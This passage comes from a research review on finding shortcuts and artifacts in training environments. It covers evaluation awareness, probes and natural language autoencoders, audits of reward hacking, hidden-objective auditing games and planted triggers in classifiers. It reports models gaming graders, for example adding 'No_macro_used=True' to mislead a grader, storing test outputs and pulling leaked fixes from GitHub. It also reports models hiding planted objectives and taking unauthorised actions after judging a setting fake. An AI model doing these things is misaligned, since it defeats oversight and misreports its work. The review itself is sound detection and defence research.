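The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but a model could represent the format of a well-known benchmark without representing that it is being tested. The same problem affects probes, because researchers usually train them to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose.

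*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the format of prompts separately from whether they came from a test. Its prompts included exam-style benchmark questions, real chat messages, chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational lines from a dialogue test. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained in the usual way, labelled 94.5% of the rewritten chat messages as tests and none of the conversational test lines. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the layout was responsible.

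When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four groups, it labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten chat messages as tests and correctly labelled every conversational test line. The probe may have learned to tell datasets apart rather than to detect testing, since all the real-use material originally came from one dataset and all the conversational test lines came from another. It also failed on two collections of harmful requests written for safety testing, labelling every prompt as real use.

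Models that judge for themselves whether something is a test also rely heavily on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell tests from real conversations. The best AUROC was 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts it was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the conversations fell to about chance.

Probes were more robust in the same study. Nayan and colleagues trained them on questions about whether the model was under its developers' oversight, then tested them on reworded versions. Their AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even for a model whose own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But rewording one set of questions is a different control from swapping the formats of test and real-use prompts, so these probes might still have failed on Devbunova's prompts.

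The steering results are harder to explain by a probe that only detects layout. When Nayan and colleagues steered the same Llama model along a test-versus-use direction at three layers, the success rate of harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Surprisingly, steering towards "test" made the model less safe, whereas suppressing such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased harmful actions. A direction that affects behaviour may therefore represent something besides the idea of a test. Nayan and colleagues' small trial with a sparse autoencoder mostly found formatting features.

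#### A model with a visible marker

Donnelly and colleagues built a model so that they could observe when it recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep adding the sign but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning.

The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, 14.8% of answers to real chat messages, and only 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every test set in that comparison, so the sign does not depend only on layout. But when the model was not told this, it relied mainly on cues typical of test questions.

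The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations earlier in each response, using tools built on the original model. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four test sets. The best version of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.717, and the best result from activation oracles was 0.632. These scores probably overstate how well the tools work, because each is the best of at least ten versions. In one test set, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a tool could do well there without detecting recognition.

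The experiment covered one model and did not include NLAs. The result is still discouraging, because the tools missed much of what the model recognised even though it used obvious cues.

Format therefore explains much of what standard probes and the models' own judgments detect. It less naturally explains why the NLA described the blackmail scene as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The distinction between reacting to format and recognising a test matters less when looking for artifacts, because a model that behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark has learned a shortcut, whether or not it also represents being in a test.

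### Later models and the environments that trained them

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned testing significantly more often than its predecessors. Its internal representations largely separated evaluations from real use, but the effects on behaviour were modest. Measurements of stated awareness sometimes disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on another model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more stated awareness in that model than in recent ones, while data from the auditing tool Petri indicated less.

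In September 2026, Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator use an NLA to review Claude Mythos 5.1 transcripts that monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. In some transcripts, the NLA readings described a test that the model never mentioned, and the model behaved well. In others, the readings described the environment as fake, and the model took an unauthorised action anyway. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always improve behaviour. Because the review covered only flagged transcripts, it can't show how common either pattern is.

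Anthropic also traced some reward hacking to particular training environments. Some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related reward hacking then appeared in environments outside its training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future runs. It did not name them as a cause of evaluation awareness. So far, only a resemblance links evaluation awareness to the honeypot-like scenes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

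A model may also recognise that it is being graded. Claude Mythos 5.1 mentioned grading more often in coding environments than in those meant to teach good conduct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a scripted shortcut) after being told not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The model's output did not mention a grader, but the NLA's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead one.

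A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, which may do more harm. Anthropic now measures how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its setting isn't real, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than Claude Mythos 5. The document that sets out Claude's intended values includes a passage, quoted in *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, that treats exploiting a mistake in a training environment as probably harmless. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 about the document, it proposed that Claude generally avoid such exploits, partly because "training environments can be difficult to tell apart from real usage".

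## How interpretability compares with behavioural tests

Researchers have rarely found an artifact and proved that a model relies on it just by looking inside the model. The table lists the main cases so far.

| Case | What raised the alarm | What named the cause | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of CoinRun levels | Levels with the coin moved | The same levels | A passable end wall; value estimates with and without a coin |
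| Scoreboard in *Sonic* | Attribution maps | Attribution maps | Training with only the scoreboard visible, and with it covered |
| Nudging trick in Video Pinball | Flippers missing from attribution maps | Maps and recordings of play | Recordings of play |
| Opponent's paddle in Pong | A readable agent's decision tree | The tree and a measured correlation | Hiding or freezing the opponent |
| Displayed score in Amidar | Attribution maps | Attribution maps | Altering the displayed score |
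| Camera angle in robot tasks | Swapped camera angles | The same swap | The same swap; internal states agreed |
| Cheese in the corner of mazes | Mazes with the cheese elsewhere | The same mazes | Edits to activations, with partial success |
| Number of rules in logic puzzles | Puzzles from a second generator | Counting rules | Puzzles with balanced rule counts |
| Taxi rides that training hardly covered | A street map rebuilt from the model's routes | Probes and counts of training states | Strengthening the position signal |
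| Untranslated answers in Claude's training data | Answers in the wrong language | Descriptions of activations | Faulty examples in the data |
| Wrong answer key in Claude's training | An answer the model had not calculated | Earlier cases with wrong keys | An attribution graph and the reward record |
| Repeated diary entries in Diplomacy | A feature for repeated messages | Reading rollouts by hand | Keyword matching |
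| "Error" for every WebAssembly test | Many sessions with the same score | Logs of those sessions | The same logs |

The first sign of a problem came from the model's behaviour in eight of the 13 cases and from an interpretability tool in five. Among those five, however, the clue in Pong came from a different agent, and the features in Diplomacy came from another model that read the agent's text. Interpretability helped to identify the cause in about half the cases. Confirming it usually meant changing the environment or checking the data.

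These counts can't be used to estimate how often interpretability finds an artifact. Researchers who inspect a model and find nothing rarely publish the result, so most published cases are successes. Several teams also chose an agent because they already knew what was wrong with it.

### Atari games made easier

In Pong, researchers got the idea from a readable agent and confirmed it by altering the game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) altered many more games, producing a collection called HackAtari with more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The games' source code is not public, so they overwrite values in the emulated console's memory during play. To freeze the opponent in Pong, for example, they read the ball's horizontal speed from memory and reset the opponent's vertical position to its previous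 value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

Most of the variations make the game easier, because an agent that did worse on a harder game might do so only because of the difficulty. To check that people could cope with the changes, the researchers analysed results from 128 volunteers, each of whom practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes and then played a variation for another 15. People did better on 13 of the 15 variations. They did slightly worse in a bank-robbing game with extra police, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

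The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The table gives scores before and after the change for people and for agents trained with two common methods, PPO and IMPALA.

| Game and change | PPO agent | IMPALA agent | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong, opponent freezes after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
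| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. The scores show that the agents depend on things people can do without, but a drop in score doesn't identify what those things are. In Kangaroo the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, but punching monkeys also earns points. An agent that earns all its points by punching monkeys will score nothing when they are gone. That drop would come from a fault in the reward, not an artifact. In Breakout only the colours changed. An agent that received simple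 masks of the objects instead of raw pixels kept almost its whole score (259 before and 256 after), so the colours probably caused the pixel agent's drop.

The Pong results are the most informative. The agents all trained with the same artifact but relied on it to very different degrees. When the opponent froze, the IMPALA agent lost only three points. Among PPO agents, the score of one that saw object masks fell from 19 to 12, while the score of one that received a list of object positions fell from 19 to −20.

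The researchers argue that only altering the environment can explicitly expose such shortcuts, because attribution maps had looked sensible in Pong. This seems right about proving that an agent working from pixels uses a shortcut. But the idea of freezing the opponent came from reading a decision tree.

### Auditing environments from their rollouts

Developers of language-model agents often start from the record of what the agent did. Zarov and colleagues audited their 147 environments this way throughout training and made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Every one to three days they extracted between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and ran four kinds of check:

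- rules that every session should obey, such as having only one final result;
- the share of sessions lost to crashes and other technical failures;
- suspicious strings in commands and outputs, such as an attempt to read the grader's files or to download code from a hosting site;
- large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment, whose submitted work they rebuilt and examined.

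They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. The next table shows how many environments needed each kind of fix. The categories overlap.

| Kind of fault | Environments | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Reference answer returned to the model | 60 | Feedback that lists the hidden tests by name |
| Sessions killed by technical limits | 49 | The sandbox runs out of memory |
| Repeat submissions graded again | 48 | The agent submits after its final result |
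| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 | A task that no answer can pass |
| Ungraded input ends the session | 24 | The session stops before any grading |
| Agents interfering with each other | 24 | Two agents write to the same file |
| Results hidden or honest work blocked | 23 | A security check rejects a legitimate program |
| Constant answers that earn much of the score | 16 | A graphics driver that always reports failure |
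| Work delegated to an existing tool | 15 | A "Rust" server that starts a Python server |
| Solution recoverable from the environment | 14 | The fix is in the version history |
| Badly designed reward | 11 | Reward grows with the number of tool calls |
| Faulty language-model graders | 11 | The grader replies without a verdict |
| Faulty task lists | 3 | Empty prompts |
| Stored answers to public test inputs | 2 | A "compiler" that looks up outputs in a table |

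Many of these problems were first found in rollouts rather than in code review. In the compiler case, an agent exploited a weakness that reviewers had missed. The task was to write a C compiler, and the grader tried to catch stored answers by testing it on altered copies of the public test programs. The copies differed from the originals only in names and spacing. The agent ran an existing compiler on the public programs and stored the outputs under a key that ignored names and spacing. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

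The audits also found agents switching to a new exploit after a repair. In one coding environment, the researchers removed the version history that contained the fixes. In a later audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

This is the best evidence for behavioural methods on accidental faults, because it covers hundreds of faults that nobody planted. But many of the entries are bugs in grading or infrastructure that have little to do with what a model learns, and most of the others leave something to search for, such as a suspicious command, a leaked string or a repeated score. An agent that ran to the right in CoinRun would leave none of these, because its commands would look normal and its rewards would be high.

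In a simulated cricket-betting environment, the model's bets won 61.8% of the time, while a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues note that this is consistent with the model remembering real results from its earlier training. The log alone isn't enough to tell whether the model remembered the results or predicted them well, because the bets look the same either way, but reading the model's activations might distinguish the two.

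#### How well models read the logs

With this many sessions, language models have to do much of the reading. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well they detect reward hacking in 517 coding rollouts, 249 of which contained none. Another model wrote the rollouts, and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it was given one rollout at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Comparison probably helps because a hack is easier to notice next to ordinary attempts.

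The models did worse on hacks that depend on what the code means than on those visible in its form. These models date from January 2026, so current ones may do considerably better. The comparison method suits reinforcement learning because training already produces several attempts at each task. But if every attempt uses the same shortcut, there is no ordinary attempt to compare them with.

### Leaked fixes and predictable loopholes

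When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent still went to where the coin used to be. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, ran a similar test for leaked version history, using 20 difficult problems from three large software projects, including Linux. Gui removed all later commits (saved versions of the code) from each repository, blocked the network and let the models only read files. This left no upstream fix to find, but Gui could still see whether a model searched for one.

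Nearly every model tried to cheat, though rarely on the easier problems. The models typically started with honest work and searched the version history when they got stuck. Some then looked for deleted commits in Git's internal storage, and some went on to search the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Gui counted routine browsing of the full history as honest, which makes the result more convincing.

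Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. That fits the leaks found in real training environments, including the 14 in which Zarov and colleagues found recoverable solutions. But Gui's study tested finished models and did not compare training with and without leaks. A capable model might also search the history without having been rewarded for it. Telling these explanations apart would require training two copies of a model, one on leaky environments and one on clean ones.

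Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which fault a model would exploit. They trained a small model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept a meaningless answer, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers define the exposure of each such pattern as

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

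where N is the number of responses in a training step, p̂ is the share of responses in which the starting model produces the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose the model writes "{" in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the model earns about three undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge always accepts but the model never writes earns none.

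The model exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six and the pattern the model produced most often in only two. So a list of a judge's faults doesn't show which fault a model will learn to exploit, just as a list of artifacts doesn't show which shortcut it has learned. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the exploit was often the only response in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforced it strongly.

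The prediction has two important limits. Lyu and colleagues first had to add the patterns through fine-tuning, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Three control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. The method also starts from a list of 14 known patterns, so it can rank those patterns but can't discover new ones.

### What behavioural tests need

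Delfosse and colleagues could run about 18,000 tests for 12 kinds of agent, but someone first had to guess which regularities to vary. Changing them one at a time can also miss a shortcut. Suppose an agent stops at the end of a level when it sees either a wall or a long platform. Removing one doesn't change its behaviour, because the agent uses the other. Testing all pairs from a list of n regularities takes n(n − 1)/2 experiments, or 1,225 for a list of 50, and still won't reveal anything missing from the list.

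Log audits don't require a guess about what the shortcut is, but they do require the shortcut to leave a visible trace. Interpretability would be most useful when researchers have no guess and the shortcut leaves no visible trace. It is hard to judge from published successes whether interpretability works in such cases, so the better evidence comes from studies in which researchers planted a fault and checked whether anyone could find it.

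### Planted faults in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared people who knew what to look for with people who didn't. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To make sure that a classifier relied on the signal, they took images the classifier did not assign to that class, added the signal, and measured how often the answer changed to the class:

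$$\text{score} = \Pr\big[f(x + \text{signal}) = \text{class} \;\big|\; f(x) \neq \text{class}\big]$$

The researchers counted a classifier as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. This check is itself a behavioural test, and it works well because they know which signal to add.

The researchers then tested explanations based on attribution maps, concept activation, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. Concept activation is related to probing and measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has chosen. When the researchers knew the signal, attribution maps and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. To simulate an investigator who doesn't know the signal, the researchers generated explanations for images without it and compared the faulty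 classifier's explanations with the normal classifier's. None of the methods could conclusively reveal the fault. Attribution maps also raised false alarms by sometimes marking the signal for classifiers that did not rely on it.

A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, and the researchers told only half of them about possible misleading signals. A control condition showed the classifier's predictions without explanations. No explanation method was effective for participants who had not been told about the signals. For those who had, only concept activation helped, and only when the signals were visible.

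The full title of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests a more hopeful finding, that some explanations may work for detecting unknown signals. The paper proposes a common measure for comparing all types of explanation on that task.

Part of the pessimistic result may not carry over to simulators. The images in the unknown-signal test did not contain the signal, so an attribution map could not highlight it. In CoinRun, the end of the level is visible whenever the coin is, so a map can highlight both, but it is hard to tell which of the two the agent needs. The effect of prior knowledge carries over better. Someone who already suspects that a Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle will read a map that highlights three objects differently from someone who doesn't.

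#### Triggers that are absent from the test data

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted a rarer kind of fault by retraining an image classifier so that 12 triggers made it mislabel images. For example, a smiley face anywhere in an image triggered the label "bullfrog", and a fork triggered "cicada". The triggers were pasted patches, changes of style, or objects that occur naturally in photographs. The patches worked in 92–98% of cases and the natural objects in 31–43%.

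The researchers gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well each method's attribution map matched the trigger's position. The baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the classifier. Most of the methods did little or no better than this baseline. This is a damaging result because finding an image with the trigger is normally the hard part, and here the researchers supplied those images.

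Seven other methods constructed images meant to produce a given wrong answer, and people then tried to recognise the trigger in those images. These methods did better despite having less information, although Casper and colleagues see much room for improvement. The best one adjusted an image generator's internal settings until the classifier reliably misclassified its pictures. The target wrong answer was still a substantial hint.

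The study had no group that searched for the triggers using behavioural tests alone, so it is better evidence about which interpretability methods work than about whether they beat such tests. Its triggers are also rare and missing from ordinary test images, unlike a typical simulator artifact such as the coin's position, which is the same in every level. Constructing inputs might still help find artifacts, because it can produce combinations that the generator never does, such as an end wall without a coin. The weak performance of attribution maps is more directly relevant, since they were unreliable even for a planted, strongly learned cue.

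### Auditing a language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game with a language model that had a hidden objective. The model first learned about errors that reward models make, and further training taught it to exploit some of them. (A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training.) Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, and it did not find the objective. Because it lacked both, its failure doesn't show which of the two the other teams needed.

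Later studies replaced the human teams with automated auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the game. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors in that work succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have been mainly another way to search the data.

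#### The game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that lists 52 preferences shared by reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. Later training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was told that the target was misaligned and had to find the root cause. This meant showing that the target had learned that its odd habits exploit known errors in reward models. Another Claude model graded the auditor's reports.

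The researchers trained the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text, without the Oxford documents. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA, including those with other interpretability tools, won less than 3% of the time. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits but none for the general idea that connects them.

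This is a clear advantage over conversation alone, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. Several details of the experiment also favour the NLA:

- The researchers made the NLA from the target model itself, so it had indirect knowledge of the Oxford documents.
- They placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer named specific habits but not the general idea.
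- To win, an auditor had to show what the model knew about its habits, and the researchers had extended the grading rules to accept evidence from the model's internals. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditors found.

The results are less favourable to the NLA when auditors have access to training data. When auditors could search only the early training text, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. When they could search all the data, they tended to look in the later stages and miss the documents, and the NLA helped.

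People who build training environments can usually search the training data, because they own the generator that produces it, so the comparison without training data is a poor guide to their work. The planted objective is also easier to put into words than most artifacts. The target model was trained on a document describing its own fault, whereas the CoinRun agent had no document stating that coins lie at the end of the level. The language-switching case is better evidence about such artifacts, because the NLA helped with an accidental fault that nobody had described to the model. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

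#### Other models with planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (2026) compares the two approaches more broadly, using 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has been trained not to admit it. An automated investigator tried to identify each model's behaviour using different sets of tools. It did best with black-box tools, especially those in which another model writes many varied prompts for the target. Interpretability tools helped in some cases. Some tools that worked well when tested alone did not help the investigator, so a tool's accuracy does not reliably predict its usefulness in an audit. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations.

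Testing with varied prompts probably also works in simulated environments, where it means generating many unusual levels or tasks. The method depends on the fault showing up in the output. A planted behaviour looks odd when it appears, but a model following an artifact can look just like one doing the task until somebody breaks the link between the artifact and the task.

In another experiment from 2026, Anthropic asked a human auditor, working with an automated one, to say which of five models were saboteurs. The auditor's confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models. The saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing, so the experiment checks that an audit works in simple cases but gives little information about faults that look like competent behaviour.

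Anthropic has used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Because the descriptions NLAs produce can be wrong, the company tries to confirm them with independent methods before fully trusting them.

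## Choosing checks and repairing the environment

A developer who builds an environment can read its generator, run it as often as needed and change it. Some of the most useful checks therefore take little effort or compute, because they don't involve the model. It makes sense to start with these checks and to inspect the model's internals only for regularities that nobody has thought to list.

| Step | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
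|---|---|---|---|
| List what the generator holds fixed | The generator's code | A few hours of reading | Regularities that come from several rules together, or from imported data |
| Measure correlations in its output | A few thousand generated tasks | Little computing time | Properties that nobody recorded; whether the model uses any of them |
| Read rollouts | Training logs | Reading time, or a language model to do the reading | Shortcuts that look like doing the task |
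| Inspect internals | Weights and activations | From seconds for an attribution map to days of GPU time for a natural language autoencoder | Which of two cues a feature responds to, if they always occur together |
| Change one thing in the environment | The generator and the trained model | A few hundred test runs | Shortcuts that nobody suspects, or that have a second cue as backup |
| Repair and retrain | The generator and the training system | A full training run | New faults that the repair creates |
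| Test again | The generator and the new model | A few hundred runs per test | Shortcuts outside the tests |

The list should include everything that the generator does not randomize or randomizes only within a narrow range. In CoinRun, this would include the rule that places the coin. The developer can then ask whether a good agent should depend on each entry.

To measure correlations, the developer generates a few thousand tasks, records whatever properties are easy to compute, and checks which predict the right answer. Among 50 irrelevant properties, two or three will typically pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

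Scoring answers that ignore the task is also useful. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that empty, constant and do-nothing answers earn roughly zero, but random guesses can still score well. In one of their environments, which used cryptographic test cases, a constant answer earned nothing. A guesser that flipped a coin for each case would have scored about 12,200, compared with 1,500 for a partial reference solution.

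Reading rollouts comes before inspecting internals because finding a visible exploit doesn't require a probe. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that detected reward hacking almost perfectly in a small model. But the model was copying a value from the prompt, which anyone could notice by reading its answer.

If the developer finds no explanation in the list or the rollouts, the choice of tool depends on the model. Attribution maps are the quickest way to start examining an agent that works from pixels, while learned features or a natural language autoencoder suit a language model. A probe is useful once the developer has a particular property to look for. The developer adds any findings from these tools to the list and still has to test them.

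The test breaks one regularity and leaves the rest alone, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun or hid the opponent in Pong. Reward may drop only because the altered scene is unlike the training scenes, so the developer should also make an irrelevant change of about the same size and compare the two drops. These tests need few runs. With 200 levels of each kind, a fall in success from 95% to 85% is more than three times its standard error.

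A repair can be too narrow. In the compiler task where an agent stored the outputs of the public test programs, the grader had varied only names and spacing, and the stored answers never failed. When Zarov and colleagues rewrote the programs more deeply, for example by re-encoding constants, the stored answers failed 98.6% of the time. They consider using new programs for every build the complete fix.

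After a repair, retraining from the start is safer than continuing from the faulty model, since Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from an earlier stage of training. Training with several random seeds also helps, because agents with equal rewards can follow different shortcuts.

### How much an alarm is worth

How much to trust an alarm depends on how common the fault is. In a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of 1,000 environments (5%) have a given fault. An internal check catches 80% of the faulty environments and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 faulty environments and 95 sound ones, so 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

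The developer then runs a behavioural check that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound environments. If the two checks make independent errors, the second confirms 36 of the 40 real faults and about five of the 95 false alarms. About 88% of the environments with two alarms are then faulty. In general,

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{two alarms}) = \frac{p\, s_1 s_2}{p\, s_1 s_2 + (1-p)\, f_1 f_2}$$

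where p is the share of environments with the fault, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the shares of faulty environments that each check flags, and f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> are the shares of sound environments that each check flags. Requiring two alarms has a price, because 14 of the 50 faults then go unconfirmed.

The formula uses the second check's overall error rates, which is correct only if the two checks' errors are independent. Otherwise the developer has to measure s<sub>2</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> among the environments that the first check flagged. The second check wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound environments, or about 48. In the worst case, all of these are among the 95 that the first check wrongly flagged. The second check then removes only half of the false alarms, and the share of real faults among environments flagged by both checks falls from 88% to about 43%. Correlated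 errors can also increase the number of missed faults. Both checks miss one of the 50 faults if their errors are independent, but five if the internal check misses everything that the behavioural check misses.

Checks can share errors when they rely on the same data. A probe fitted on ordinary CoinRun levels and a test on new levels from the same generator would both miss the coin's fixed position. Language-model judges can also share weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model under one judge. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30–34%.

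For a common fault, one alarm may be enough. Zarov and colleagues found leaked answers in 60 of 147 environments. At that rate, an alarm from the internal check in the example would be right about 85% of the time.

### How often training has to break the pattern

The most direct repair is to include training cases where the artifact and the intended cue disagree. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun levels, but their maze agents kept using location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. They didn't test any share of random coin placements between zero and 2%, so a smaller share might also have worked.

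Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of pattern-breaking levels in three grid worlds. When the cheese was normally in the corner, agents needed it to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels. They also needed about 10% pattern-breaking levels in a game with keys and chests. When the cheese was normally on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.

#### Cues for using a tool

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. They added a cue to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The cue gave no information about whether a search was necessary. They then added the same cue to maths problems and measured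 how much more often the model searched the web.

The table shows the effect of the answer-tag cue. The first column gives the share of training prompts with the cue that were paired with search. The other columns give the percentage-point increase in searches on DeepMath, a difficult set of maths problems, and GSM8K, an easier one.

| Cue and search agree | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
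| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect largely vanishes somewhere between 80% and 70%. This threshold is rough because each row comes from a single 30-step training run with one cue. Another cue, a tag that looked like a web index entry, raised searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points at full agreement.

The model learned the shortcut only for the tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths problems. Putting cues that suggested code in the maths problems had little effect on how often it ran code for factual questions. If this holds more widely, a shortcut may appear only after an agent has become good at a task, so finding none early in training doesn't rule out one appearing later.

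Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call cost 0.5:

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

The cue's effect fell to between 0 and 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths problems held up. An advantage of this repair is that nobody has to know what the cue is, only which decision it might affect. It is less clear how the repair works. At full agreement, no training prompt combined the cue with a maths problem, so the penalty can't have applied to the mistake the test measures. It may have discouraged unnecessary searches on factual questions, which did carry the cue, or on maths problems without it.

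#### Why the thresholds differ

These percentages have different denominators. In CoinRun, 2% is the share of all levels that break the pattern. In the tool study, the 80% agreement covers only prompts with the cue, so a fifth of those prompts broke the pattern, yet the shortcut persisted.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much reward an agent loses by following the shortcut. Let α be the share of training cases that break the pattern, Δ the average return that the shortcut loses in those cases, and ε the shortfall in return at which training stops. Training can end with the shortcut in place whenever

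$$\alpha\,\Delta \le \varepsilon$$

This refines the bound from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who allowed for the largest possible loss, Δ = 1.

An agent that misses the coin in CoinRun loses the whole reward, so Δ is large and a small α is enough. In the maze with a small cheese region, α is large because most levels break the exact pattern, but Δ is small because an agent that heads for the corner and then looks around still finds the cheese nearby. In the tool study, an unnecessary search usually leaves the final answer correct, so Δ is close to zero and reward does little to discourage the habit. The small Δ doesn't explain why the effect disappeared at 70% agreement. Perhaps the cue no longer predicted when a search was useful well enough for the model to learn it in 30 steps.

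Longer training can reduce ε, and in the maze with the dish it slightly lowered the share needed. How easily the agent learns each cue probably matters too. The dish and the cheese are both objects the agent has to recognise, whereas a corner never moves.

### Finding the cases that break the pattern

A developer who doesn't know the artifact can't deliberately add exceptions to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge, which is to train mostly on levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. A simple estimate of regret is the highest return the agent has ever earned on a level minus its current average there. If an agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so training repeats them.

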